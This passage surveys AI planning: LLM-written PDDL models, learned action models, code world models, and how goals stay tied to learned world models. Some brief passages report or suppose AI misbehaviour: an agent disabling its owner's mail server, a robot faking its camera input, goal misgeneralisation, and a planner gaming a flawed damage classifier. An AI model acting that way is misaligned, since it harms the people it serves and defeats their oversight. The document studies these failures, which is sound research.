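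Patel asked why researchers could not start with a language model and add reinforcement learning afterwards, noting that such models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is more like standard planning, because the consequences of a step can be computed, while a program has to learn the consequences of its actions in the physical world. He admitted that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful in principle, but said that in practice it always had been. Patel maintained in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025) that learning by imitation and learning from reward complement each other.

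Go is the best example for Sutton's argument. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned from human games. The following year, AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself, beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and losing does no harm. A haulage company can't let a program learn to drive by crashing real trucks, and a simulator that could replace the road is itself a world model that has to be built or learned.

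Sutton's lesson is also hard to test on language models. If they continue to improve, this will count as a success for computation, and if something overtakes them, it will count as a failure of human knowledge, so either outcome would fit the lesson. Sutton told Patel it was an interesting question whether language models are a case of the lesson at all. Patel's position looks stronger for now, since adding reinforcement learning to language models has continued to produce large gains.

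### Why the change came when it did

Several founders of the expert-system industry discussed why it declined at a 2018 meeting, recorded in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018). Feigenbaum recalled asking the president of Fujitsu's laboratories in 1987 for a message to take back to the United States. The president answered, "Tell them it's too hard to get the knowledge." Others at the meeting blamed poor managers, difficult tools or a lack of customers. The reasons for the decline had little to do with philosophy or neural networks.

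The collapse of the Lisp-machine market in 1987 hurt companies that depended on those computers. But Paul Harmon, who wrote a newsletter about the industry, pointed out that the companies selling tools for personal computers and mainframes faded at about the same time, so expensive hardware can't explain their decline. Lisp met resistance even on ordinary machines. When Feigenbaum tried to sell expert-system software to Shell's computing department, a manager thought he was crazy to want Lisp on the company's computer.

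Government money also gave the industry early sales that did not last. Brad Allen of Inference, one of the main suppliers, said his company was earning a million dollars a month soon after its product came out. Many buyers were government agencies and others trying out the technology, who later decided that it was too expensive or that they could do the work themselves. The later cuts removed customers as well as research grants. Memories of this period are not always reliable. Brian McCune, who built military systems, remembered that officials spared AI funding in 1989 because one logistics application had paid for 25 years of research. That sounds like the claim about DART, which did not go into use until the following year.

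Cheaper ordinary software took over much of what remained. In the mid-1980s, staff from the database company Oracle attended one of Feigenbaum's tutorials and told him they could put the same technique inside their own product. Hand-written knowledge survived in the "business rules" software that some of the old suppliers later sold. This software applied procedures that companies already had in manuals, so it did not require interviews with specialists. According to Harmon, the bank Wells Fargo had about 300 people working on such rules.

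The cost of upkeep is a weaker explanation for the largest systems. Feigenbaum put XCON's maintenance at $2.7 million a year in 1987, about a tenth of the estimated annual saving. Smaller companies may have found the same work harder to justify. Software Memories adds that expert systems could not use data, which must have put them at a greater disadvantage as companies accumulated records.

These commercial troubles explain the crash of the late 1980s well, and they probably steered students and grants towards other subjects, but they don't explain why researchers chose learning. The philosophical critiques don't explain the timing, because Dreyfus published his in 1965. The spread of the internet and cheaper computing fit the dates of deep learning's rise much better, and they supplied labelled pictures, huge collections of text and the means to train on them.

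In his notes on McDermott, McCarthy wrote that the only real way to beat the logicists was to find a different method that was a lot better. Learning met that condition first in speech and vision, where nobody could write adequate rules. It took much longer in planning, and even the language model that outperformed the planners in 2026 needed hand-written operators and a goal formula.

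## Planning models written by language models or learned from experience

Several groups are now trying to produce planning models automatically. Some have a language model write one from an English description, and others learn one from records of past actions.

### From a description to a plan

A PDDL task has two files. The domain file holds the predicates and operators, and the problem file holds the objects, the initial state and the goal. Most systems that start from English work roughly like this:

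1. A person describes the task.
2. A language model writes the problem file, and in some systems the domain file too.
3. A syntax checker looks for mistakes such as a missing bracket or an undeclared predicate.
4. A planner searches for a plan.
5. If the checker or the planner fails, the language model receives the error message and edits the files.
6. Once the planner succeeds, the system returns the plan.

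LLM+P, an early system from 2023, wrote only the problem file. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) points out that it needed a finished domain file and a matching example. A delivery company using it would already have the actions *load*, *drive* and *unload* in its domain file, and the language model would only turn "take the parcel from Paris to London" into an initial state and the goal at(parcel, London).

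Translating only the goal is easier still. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, gave six language models goals that video game testers had written in informal English. All six translated more than 92 per cent correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 96 per cent. Some mistakes came from ambiguous wording, and others from things that were hard to express in the domain.

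Writing the domain file is much harder, because the language model has to choose the predicates and use them consistently. If *load* makes a parcel "in" a truck but *unload* requires it to be "aboard", the planner can't unload the parcels it has loaded, so it can't find a plan to deliver them.

### PDDLCoder

Laule and colleagues' own system, PDDLCoder, writes both files, working like a coding assistant. Its language model can edit files, check syntax and run a planner, and it chooses which tool to use next for up to 50 rounds. It can also call a second language model to criticise the plan. This critic receives the English description and the plan but not the PDDL, and looks for steps that could not work in reality.

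For the test, the researchers set aside four domains: lifts, satellites, the Towers of Hanoi, and a new one where a robot arm sorts coloured rings onto pegs. These contained 106 problems, with plans of 2 to 557 steps. The descriptions named the actions but left out the predicates, preconditions and effects. A simulator with the correct rules then carried out each plan, which counted as a success only if every action was possible and the goal was met at the end.

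| Method (all using DeepSeek V4 Flash) | Problems solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | 95 | 89.6% |
| PDDLCoder without the plan critic | 73 | 68.9% |
| PDDLCoder with editing tools only | 68 | 64.2% |
| PDDLCoder's tools in a fixed order | 60 | 56.6% |
| NL2Plan, an earlier generator | 48 | 45.3% |
| VML_PDDL, an earlier generator | 37 | 34.9% |
| Direct planning with step-by-step reasoning | 79 | 74.5% |
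| Direct planning with self-correction | 74 | 69.8% |

Much of PDDLCoder's lead over the earlier generators came from avoiding syntax errors. NL2Plan produced invalid files for 34 problems and VML_PDDL for 52, while PDDLCoder produced none. Direct planning with step-by-step reasoning did well on smaller problems but solved none with more than 100 objects.

Laule and colleagues ran each method only once per problem, so small differences may be due to chance. The choice of language model mattered at least as much as the method. PDDLCoder solved 65 problems with Gemma 4 31b but none with Llama 4 Scout, because Llama 4 Scout kept repeating edits that did not fix its syntax errors.

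### A ring with another ring on top

One of the ring problems shows how a planning model can be valid but wrong. It has five pegs and four rings, and each ring has to end up on the peg of its own colour. The red ring is already in place. The green ring is on the yellow peg, the yellow ring on the blue peg, and the pink ring on the green peg.

In PDDLCoder's first draft, the operator *pick* had three preconditions: the arm is at the peg, the gripper is empty, and the ring is on that peg. It did not require the ring to be on top. The files passed the syntax check and the planner found an 11-step plan. The trouble starts once the arm has fetched the yellow ring:

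| Step | Predicted result | Real result |
|---|---|---|
| Place the yellow ring on the yellow peg | Yellow and green rings share the peg | Yellow ring lies on top of the green one |
| Pick up the green ring | Arm holds the green ring | Arm holds the yellow ring again |
| Place it on the green peg | Green ring is in place | Yellow ring lies on top of the pink one |
| Pick up the pink ring | Arm holds the pink ring | Arm holds the yellow ring again |
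| Place it on the pink peg | All the rings are in place | Yellow ring is on the pink peg, green and pink have not moved |

The plan critic detected the mistake. The language model then added a predicate for empty pegs and allowed the arm to place a ring only on an empty peg. The planner found a new 15-step plan, which moved the pink ring first and worked in the simulator.

The repaired model is still wrong because it bans stacking. Suppose there are five rings on five pegs and two of them need to swap places. The arm can lift a ring, but the only empty peg is the one that ring just left, so the planner would report that no plan exists. A real arm could swap them by briefly resting one ring on top of another. The model also fails if a problem starts with two rings on one peg, because it would still let the arm take the lower one. A faithful model would record which ring lies on which and let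 the arm pick up only a ring with nothing on top.

PDDLCoder writes new files for every problem, so the ban did no harm here. If a company reused the domain file for later problems, the ban would still apply.

### Why finding a plan proves little

A planner can only check whether the goal is reachable in the model it is given. This exposes some mistakes, such as an *unload* operator that never puts the parcel in the city. But leaving out a precondition never makes a correct plan invalid, and it usually makes some incorrect plans valid. If *drive* lacks its road precondition, the planner can still use every real route, but it can also drive across the Irish Sea. Missing deletions usually make problems easier too, which is why HSP ignored deletions when computing its estimates. Counting solved problems therefore favours models that allow impossible actions.

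The PDDLCoder results give some idea of how often this happens. Without the plan critic, the planner found plans for 101 of the 106 problems, and 28 of those plans failed in the simulator. With the critic, 9 of 104 plans failed.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SPAR*, generated planning domains for 30 kinds of drone task, and a planner solved 95 per cent of the problems. The researchers had first fixed any remaining syntax errors by hand, so a fully automatic system would have scored lower. When they tested plans from the generated domains in the correct ones, and vice versa, the plans from the correct domains worked more often, as one would expect if the generated domains were missing conditions.

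A newer system has a similar headline figure. Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, describe LLM-DMGR, which works in three stages:

1. A language parser and two databases of word meanings pick out relations in the description, such as that a robot has a gripper.
2. The language model writes one action at a time, and a syntax checker and another call to a language model look for errors in each.
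3. Planners try the finished domain on one practice problem. If they all fail, two language-model agents debate the cause and suggest changes.

The researchers then kept each domain fixed and tested it on ten new problems. Across ten domains from planning competitions, planners solved 95 per cent of the problems with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the language model and 93 per cent with GPT-5 mini. When the same models wrote the domain in a single attempt, planners solved 53 and 71 per cent. In Barman, the hardest domain, LLM-DMGR scored 47 and 33 per cent, and every other method scored zero.

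However, a problem counted as solved if a planner found a plan in the generated model. Nobody ran the plans in the correct domain, so the 95 per cent is not comparable with PDDLCoder's 89.6 per cent. Liu and colleagues did check what share of the correct preconditions and effects the generated models contained. The averages were between 97 and 99 per cent, but the check did not count wrong conditions that the language model added. In the Movie domain, the planners solved every problem even though 15 per cent of the effects were missing.

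### Ways of checking a generated model

The most thorough check compares the generated model with a correct one. Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026), in *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, use this score:

score = ½ × (share of correct plans that work in the generated model + share of generated plans that work in the correct model)

Suppose *drive* has lost its road precondition. All the plans from the correct model still work in the generated model, but perhaps only 20 of 100 plans from the generated model work in the correct one. The score is then ½ × (1 + 0.2) = 0.6. The low second share means the generated model allows too much, whereas a low first share would mean it forbids too much.

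Oswald and colleagues also tested two kinds of feedback for improving a draft. One gives the language model a known plan that the draft wrongly rejects, which is a good way to expose conditions that are too strict. The other uses landmarks, which here are sets of actions from which every correct plan must include at least one. A delivery plan without *unload*, for example, skips a necessary step, so a draft that accepts it may be missing a condition.

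Each feedback message leads to a different revised draft, so the researchers had a program search through the possible messages. It kept a tree of drafts and chose which to revise next mainly by how few known plans each one rejected. With GPT-5 mini, the average score over eight domains rose from 54 per cent without feedback to 72 per cent with landmarks and search. Picking a landmark message at random did almost as well, at 71 per cent.

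Perfect scores were much rarer. GPT-5 mini got 17 in 160 attempts without feedback, and 35 with the method that produced the most. With both kinds of feedback and the search, it wrote at least one perfect model for every domain, though in one domain only one of 20 attempts was perfect. A user without a correct model to compare against would have trouble identifying that attempt.

*Text2World* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared generated domains with correct ones condition by condition. The researchers collected 103 domains and gave the language models a list of predicates and a general description of each action. Their score penalises both missing and unnecessary conditions. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 65 per cent on preconditions and 67 per cent on effects after three chances to correct its syntax. The researchers checked one model's errors by hand and found that most were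 omitted preconditions or effects. The scores are somewhat harsh, because a generated domain can lose marks for a reasonable choice that differs from the reference. *Agent2World* (2025), which divides the work among several language-model agents, later beat Text2World's three-correction method by about 15 points.

Most people who want a planning model generated don't already have a correct one to compare it with. They could ask another language model to check the generated model, but the results so far are poor. Hu and colleagues found that a language model's judgements of generated actions agreed with people's only slightly more often than chance.

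In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) found much the same for problem files. They inspected 24 files by hand, and GPT-4.1 mini's verdicts matched theirs on 13. The model accepted 3 files that misrepresented the task and rejected 8 that were correct. In one group of domains, repairs lowered the share of files that matched the reference from 67 to 57 per cent.

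The gap between passing the automatic checks and matching the reference was widest for problems with times and quantities. With a worked example in the prompt, 73 per cent of the files for these problems passed every check, including the one by the language model, but only 7 per cent matched the reference. Rosa and colleagues caution that a file can differ from the reference without being wrong, but common errors included omitting what the plan should minimise and some of the starting quantities.

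PDDLCoder's critic was more useful, perhaps because it used a newer language model and judged a plan rather than a PDDL file. A dispatcher who can't read PDDL can likewise spot the error in a plan that has a truck drive across the sea.

But reading a plan reveals only the faults in the model that affect that plan. A person can also list actions that should be impossible, such as taking the lower ring or loading a parcel that is in another city, and have a program check that the model forbids them. These tests are quick to rerun after every change. Someone still has to think of them, which brings back part of the qualification problem.

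### Learning operators from recorded actions

A haulier whose trucks already report their movements can also learn operators from those reports. *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (2017) introduced a cautious way to learn them when a failed action is expensive. The method learns from plans that people or programs carried out successfully, along with the facts that held before and after each action.

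To learn an action's preconditions, the program first assumes that every fact it could check is necessary. It then drops any fact that was false on an occasion when the action succeeded. If s₁ to sₖ are the states in which someone carried out action a, what remains is:

pre(a) = s₁ ∩ s₂ ∩ … ∩ sₖ

If every recorded drive was on a two-way road, the program will infer that *drive* requires roads in both directions between the start and the destination. The planner will then avoid one-way roads until the records include a truck using one.

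Effects are easier to learn. If a fact was false before the action and true afterwards, the action must have added it. If a fact was true before and after every recorded use, the program can't determine whether the action would have added it, but this doesn't matter because the fact is then a precondition and will be true anyway.

*Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) explains that any plan made with a model that is safe in this sense also works with the real operators. But a planner using such a model may find no plan when one exists.

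In *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (2021), Juba, Le and Stern extended the method to operators with variables, so that one truck's journey also provides information about the other trucks. They proved that the number of recorded plans needed grows only in proportion to the potential size of the model. In tests on twelve competition domains, the program learned the real operators from at most two recorded plans.

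Language models tend to leave out conditions, whereas this method of learning from experience includes too many. A haulier could use both by running any plan the learned model allows and having a dispatcher review plans that only the language model's draft allows.

The guarantee depends on good records. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (2023) extends the method to quantities such as fuel, and assumes that every recorded state includes the value of every variable. Few companies have such records. The guarantee also covers only conditions that the vocabulary can express. If there is no predicate for ice and all the recorded drives took place in summer, the learned operator will allow a truck onto an icy road.

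### Inventing predicates

Somebody therefore still has to choose the predicates, even when the operators are learned. That choice is especially hard in robotics, because a robot's sensors measure positions and angles rather than facts such as "the gripper is holding the cup".

In *ExoPredicator* (2025), a model that handles both images and text takes a recorded attempt at a task and proposes concepts that could help with planning. The system then turns each concept into a short Python function. A function could make at(truck, depot) true whenever the truck is within 50 metres of the gate in the haulier example, or compare heights to find which ring is on top in the rings example.

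The system keeps the set of predicates that best helps the planner find plans similar to the successful demonstrations with little computation. This test could discard a predicate that matters only in accidents if none of the demonstrations showed an accident.

*SkillWrapper* (2025) starts from theory instead. It works out what the predicates must capture for the planner's plans to work and for the planner to find a plan whenever one exists, then uses these conditions to guide how it invents new predicates. The system planned long tasks on real robots without hand-written abstractions.

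Invented predicates can only use information the program receives. ExoPredicator assumes it already has all the object features it needs, so it could not invent a predicate for a wet parcel without a moisture reading.

Language models also seem to handle actions better than the facts those actions depend on and change. Banihashemi, Patel and Lespérance (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains*, asked GPT-4o to simplify existing domains, for example by merging "book a hotel" and "book an Airbnb" into a single action. It generally produced useful results in simple settings, but was better at merging actions than at adjusting the fluents (the facts that can change) to match.

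### World models written as program code

A world model can also be an ordinary program, with one function that lists the possible actions and another that returns the next state. Programs suit card games and other tasks with arithmetic or hidden information, which are awkward to write in basic PDDL. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes two early systems of this kind from 2024, WorldCoder and GIF-MCTS.

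Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, had a language model write such programs for games. The system plays a few games with random moves and records them. The language model then uses the rules and the records to write the game in Python. Every recorded move becomes a test, and the language model revises its code until all the tests pass or it runs out of attempts. A conventional search program uses the finished code to look ahead and choose moves. The researchers tested the system on ten games, including four newly invented ones. It did at least as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly in nine of the ten.

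A language model could instead predict each new state itself. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,632 tasks, and the best of 20 models, GPT-6 Astra, got 49.6 per cent right. The models averaged only 5.1 per cent when a change had to spread to other objects that depended on it, which is the ramification problem again. A program with a correct rule for such changes applies it every time. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) adds that people can inspect the code and replay its results exactly.

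A model written as code can pass every test and still be missing an important rule. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studied a small board game with a tiebreak that decided only 2.5 per cent of random games but about half of the games between competent players. A model without the tiebreak passed all the tests and was right about at least 98 per cent of the states that came up in its own search. It won only 40 per cent of its games, while a correct model won about 50 per cent.

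Aguilar Martín gives a formula for the expected harm:

danger = play cost × (1 − rarity)ᴺ

The expected loss from a missing rule is the amount it lowers the win rate multiplied by the chance that the test misses it. Leaving out the tiebreak lowers the win rate by about 9 percentage points, and the tiebreak comes up in 2.5 per cent of random games. With 20 test games, the chance of missing it is 0.975²⁰, or about 60 per cent, so the expected loss is about 5.5 points. With 100 games, the chance of missing it falls to 8 per cent. If a rule comes up in only one random game in a thousand, a 100-game test will miss it about nine times out of ten.

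Planners make this worse because they choose whatever the model favours, including shortcuts that exist only in the model, such as a closed bridge.

Choosing better tests helps more than running more of them. In another of Aguilar Martín's games, a faulty model passed 2,000 random games and then lost every real game. Replacing one of those random games with one played by a competent player exposed the fault. This requires a player that already has the correct rules, but a haulier could do something similar by having a careful driver try the planner's routes.

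The language model reliably encoded the rules in its instructions, but it never worked out the missing rule from recorded games, even when the researcher showed it more examples or chose examples to reveal that rule. *Mind-Studio* (2026) relies on a similar kind of repair. After each draft, it replays recorded data and asks the language model to correct up to 20 mismatches at a time.

### Which costs fall and which remain

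Writing a first draft of a planning model has become very cheap. Aguilar Martín spent about $2 on language models for all the experiments, which included many complete game models. Project Halo cost $10,000 a page, though it dealt with chemistry, which is far more complex than board games. A haulier no longer needs someone who knows PDDL to write the first version of *load* or to find a missing bracket.

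Language models also do much of the organising and formalising that expert-system developers found difficult. They help less with knowledge that nobody has written down, such as a dispatcher's habit of avoiding one depot on Fridays, unless the company's records show it.

Testing still takes a lot of work, since a generated model needs the same rounds of test cases and corrections as PUFF's rules did. It may also take up a larger share of the work than before, because a language model can produce ten drafts in an afternoon, but someone has to decide which of them, if any, is right.

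A language model makes one part of maintenance easier, because it can rewrite the operators whenever the business changes. But it may alter something else in the process, so the company has to repeat its tests after every revision. It may also rename or redefine a predicate that existing goals use.

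## Keeping goals explicit when the world model is learned

A hand-written planner can use the goal at(parcel, depot) because its operators contain the same predicate. Many learned world models have no named facts, so researchers have tried connecting goals to them through pictures, rewards, plain-language instructions and formulas over learned predicates.

To compare them, suppose a haulier first wants a parcel at the depot and then decides that it must also arrive undamaged. In PDDL terms, the goal becomes:

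at(parcel, depot) ∧ ¬damaged(parcel)

Once the operators also record damage, the planner will reject any plan that the model predicts will break the parcel, and anyone who knows the notation can see what has changed.

### A formula over learned predicates

*Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (Asai, Kajino and colleagues, 2021) describes Latplan, a system that learns its own predicates from pictures. It trains on unlabelled pairs of images showing a puzzle before and after a move. A network learns to compress each image into a string of bits (between 50 and 300 in most of the tests) and to rebuild the image from them. It also sorts the moves into actions and writes these in PDDL.

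To set a goal, the user supplies a picture of the finished puzzle. Latplan turns it into a formula, shortened here:

```
(and (z3) (not (z7)) ... (z199))
```

An ordinary planner then finds a plan, and Latplan turns each step back into a picture. The goal formula is separate from the planner, but people can only understand the picture it came from. They can't read the formula itself because nobody chose what variables such as z7 mean, and these variables may not match any human concept.

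Asai and colleagues tested new goals on a version of the 8-puzzle, in which numbered tiles slide around a 3 × 3 grid. When the goal was the usual finished arrangement, the newest version of Latplan produced valid plans for 39 of 40 problems. When the goals were random arrangements, it solved 33. An earlier version solved 39 with either kind of goal, so new goals don't necessarily make the results worse. Across all the puzzles, 14 of the 270 plans the newest version found were wrong, although its learned model allowed them.

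To set the goal, the haulier would need a photograph of an undamaged parcel at the depot. Latplan treats such a picture as a complete description, so the plan would also have to leave every truck and forklift where the photograph shows it. Asai and colleagues give the example of a user who wants only tiles 0, 1 and 2 in the right places and cannot specify that. An engineer could try to include only the bits that record damage in the goal, but the network may have spread that information over many bits that also depend on other things.

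The bits might also not record damage at all. Latplan did badly on a Towers of Hanoi puzzle with only 256 states, and the researchers suspect this was partly because some features rarely appeared in the training pictures. Damaged parcels are rare too. If a dented box and an intact one produce the same bits, both versions of the haulier's goal become the same formula, and the planner will report success whether or not the parcel is dented.

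### A picture as the goal

Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC compares pictures without turning them into formulas. Its developers first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video, according to *World Models* (2026). They then trained a second network on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video to predict the results of the arm's movements. The robot videos had no labels for the task or success.

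The first network turns each picture into an embedding, a list of 360,448 numbers. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) explains how the robot uses a photograph of the desired result:

1. The program samples 800 possible movements.
2. For each one, it predicts the embedding that would follow and measures its distance from the embedding of the goal.
3. It samples new movements close to the best ones, and refines them in this way ten times.
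4. The robot makes the chosen movement, takes a new picture and starts again.

The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding numbers in the two lists. If embeddings had only three numbers and the goal were (2, 0, 1), a predicted result of (1, 0, 1) would be at distance 1 and a predicted result of (2, 3, 1) at distance 3, so the robot would choose the movement that leads to the first.

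The researchers tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data, with ten trials of each task in each. They compared it with Octo, a model that had learned by imitation and could also take a picture as its goal:

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
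| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

These are good results for unfamiliar rooms, but people did some of the planning. In the pick-and-place tasks, they also supplied a picture of the object in the gripper and another of it near its destination, and the program switched between goals after a fixed number of steps. They had tried several camera positions before finding one that worked well.

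The haulier might have nothing to edit, because a photograph of a parcel at the depot normally already shows it undamaged. But a photograph doesn't specify that the parcel's condition matters and the forklift's position doesn't. The program weighs each difference from the photograph by how much it changes the embedding. If a dent adds 5 to the distance and a forklift in the wrong place adds 50, the program will dent the parcel when that helps it move the forklift to the position in the photograph. This resembles a set of PDDL3 preferences whose weights nobody chose. A photograph of a closed box also can't show whether the vase inside is broken.

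### A reward computed from predictions

In MuZero and in Dreamer, a family of programs that Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2019, the goal takes the form of a reward. A designer might give a reward of 1 when the parcel arrives and 0 at every other step. Both programs learn to predict this reward. MuZero scores a sequence of n actions like this:

score = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿv

Here r₁ to rₙ are the predicted rewards, v is an estimate of the rewards that follow, and γ is slightly less than 1, so earlier rewards count more. Dreamer instead uses its predictions to train a separate network, which then chooses actions without looking ahead.

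Suppose γ is 0.9, a rough track takes two steps, and a smooth road takes four. The track scores 0.9 and the road 0.9³, or about 0.73, so the program takes the track. The haulier then changes the reward so that only undamaged parcels count. If half the parcels break on the track, its score should fall to 0.45 and the program should switch to the road.

A programmer can read the reward function and make this change in one line. But the program acts on its learned estimates, which still reflect the old reward. Until someone retrains it, v will be too high for a truck on the rough track. Asai and colleagues similarly point out that MuZero needs massive amounts of data to learn estimates that apply to only one task.

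An engineer could calculate new rewards for old journeys and retrain the program on those, if the records include damage. MuZero's model may need more retraining than Dreamer's, because its training did little to make it represent damage when damage had no effect on the reward. Dreamer also learns to reconstruct its camera images, so its model is more likely to represent visible damage.

Plan2Explore, a 2020 system based on Dreamer, directly tested whether a learned model could be used with new rewards. It explored simulated environments without any reward, then learned new tasks inside its own model without further practice in those environments. It did almost as well as a version that had received the rewards from the start. How much more practice a new goal requires may therefore depend largely on whether the model learned about more than the old goal.

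### An instruction in plain language

A vision-language-action model controls a robot by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. The haulier can change the goal by adding the word "undamaged" to the instruction. A written goal is the easiest kind to read and edit, but its effect depends on what the network learned from its training examples.

Some models hardly used their instructions. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) gave the model OpenVLA-OFT blank instructions. The model's results on a set of object-handling tasks stayed much the same, and only those on long tasks fell significantly. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) replaced an instruction to put salad dressing in a basket with "xxx", and the robot made nearly the same movements as before. When the salad dressing was removed, the robot grasped at the place where the bottle usually stood.

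Ordinary training can easily produce this behaviour. If every training picture of a particular table comes with the same instruction, the network can predict the right movements from the picture alone, and learning what the words mean would not improve its predictions during training.

*LA4VLA* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a model that seemed to follow instructions well. Opposite instructions led to clearly different movements, and the model scored 0.95 on one measure of this. The score dropped to 0.16 when the researchers removed the camera picture and to 0.37 when they used one that didn't match. They conclude that standard training doesn't tie actions firmly to language. Some of the drop may be due to the unfamiliar input, since a robot rarely has to work without its camera.

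Two studies from October 2026 suggest that newer models depend more on their instructions. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports that random sentences lowered the success of all four models tested, by amounts that varied with the task. According to *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 reacted strongly to empty instructions and to words about direction. They reacted much less to rephrasing, which is usually desirable. They also reacted much less to the names of objects that weren't there, and a robot with this weakness might fetch the wrong parcel when the right one is missing.

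"Undamaged" is probably harder to follow than a direction, because it affects how the robot should handle the parcel throughout the journey.

### Stated and pursued goals

A system can take an explicit goal as input without pursuing it. A PDDL planner checks the goal formula before it returns a plan, so changing the formula changes which plans it can return. V-JEPA 2-AC compares the predicted result of each candidate movement with the goal picture. A network that turns instructions directly into movements has no step that checks the movements against the instructions.

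A program can also learn to pursue something other than its reward. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which a coin was always at the right end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the program often ran past it to the end. During training, going right had earned the same reward as going for the coin, so the reward alone could not determine which one the program would learn.

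Language-model agents generally follow their instructions, but they can do so in harmful ways. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that was trying to keep a secret for someone other than its owner. The agent could have asked that person to change a password, but it disabled its own mail server, which its owner also needed. The researchers compare this to the frame problem because the agent failed to account for the wider effects of its action. It pursued secrecy without meeting the unstated condition that the owner's email should keep working.

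One way to test whether a goal controls a system's behaviour is to change only the goal. The haulier could give a robot the same 100 deliveries with and without the word "undamaged". If the robot chose the smooth road 30 times in both cases, the word probably had little effect on the route. If it chose the smooth road 30 times without the word and 90 times with it, the robot was responding to the word, but it might have learned only to avoid rough tracks and not to protect parcels in other ways.

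### When retraining changes what a goal refers to

A goal that worked with one world model may have no clear meaning in the next. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of states and objects in a model. His example is an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model that doesn't include atoms, it can no longer evaluate its goal.

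Developers have to retrain Latplan from scratch when they add an object, and the variable z7 may then stand for something else. If someone reused an old goal formula, the planner would accept it without an error and pursue a goal nobody chose.

De Blanc proposes translating the goal with a map φ from the new states to the old ones. If φ(t | s) is the probability that new state s corresponds to old state t, the new state's value is:

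U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U_old(t), summed over all old states t

To find φ, a program also searches for a map in the other direction. It adjusts both maps until each model predicts, as accurately as possible, what the other predicts about actions and observations.

In de Blanc's test, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that there are five places. The program found this map, and the last column applies it to a different goal:

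| New place | Corresponding old place | Value if the goal is the right-hand end | Value if the goal is the second place from the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent keeps its original goal because it can see when it is at an end. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same.

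Because the method compares only how states behave, it can't always recover their meaning. If a truck carries broken and intact parcels the same way and no sensor can distinguish them, the program can't determine which new state means "damaged".

A simpler repair is to store the goal in a form that retraining doesn't affect. Users of Latplan or V-JEPA 2-AC can keep the goal photograph and encode it again with the new network. A reward function can stay the same if it uses the original records, though the program has to learn new estimates. An instruction needs no translation, but the retrained network may respond to it differently.

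The haulier could also keep a few hundred photographs of damaged and intact parcels and check, after each retraining, that the system still tells them apart. High average accuracy would not be enough, because damaged parcels are too rare to affect it much. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) likewise warns that accurate predictions don't make a world model safe and that errors can persist through updates.

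De Blanc considered defining an agent's goals entirely by what it senses, since its senses don't change when its model does. He rejected this because people care about the world outside the agent's senses, and the agent might manipulate its own readings. For example, a robot could satisfy a goal about camera pictures by holding a photograph of an intact parcel in front of the lens.

### The pointers problem

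A goal can refer to the wrong thing even if nobody retrains the model. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth named this the pointers problem in 2020. People's goals concern things as they understand them, including things they can't observe, and a machine's model may contain nothing that corresponds to those things. *The Pointers Problem Distilled* points out that a system trained only on people's judgements will pursue what they believe is good, even when they are mistaken.

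Suppose a dispatcher looks at each box on arrival and records whether it is damaged. The dispatcher cares about the vase inside but can see only the box. A network trained on these records may learn to predict whether the box looks damaged, which usually indicates whether the vase is damaged. A planner that searches for high scores from this network could then choose a bad plan, such as putting a broken vase in a new box.

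One possible repair is to use the learned model's internal activations to detect damage. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier on a language model's activations to judge the model's answers, and an engineer could try training one to detect broken vases. But suppose the training labels come from the dispatcher's records, which are right about 990 of 1,000 parcels. A classifier that detects real damage will disagree with the records ten times, while one that predicts what the dispatcher will write can match them all, so training favours the second. Opening the boxes would correct the records, but only for damage that an inspection can reveal.

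Some goals have no good translation into the terms of a learned world model. For example, a person may want to avoid upsetting a ghost, but an accurate model of the world won't contain one. The person then has to decide what, if anything, the goal should become.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a symbolic model alongside their predictive one and measure the error between them. Goals could then be stated in those symbols, and the agent could detect when the two models diverge, which would help when retraining changes the predictive model. But a close match would not prove that the symbol for "damaged" means what the haulier means by it.

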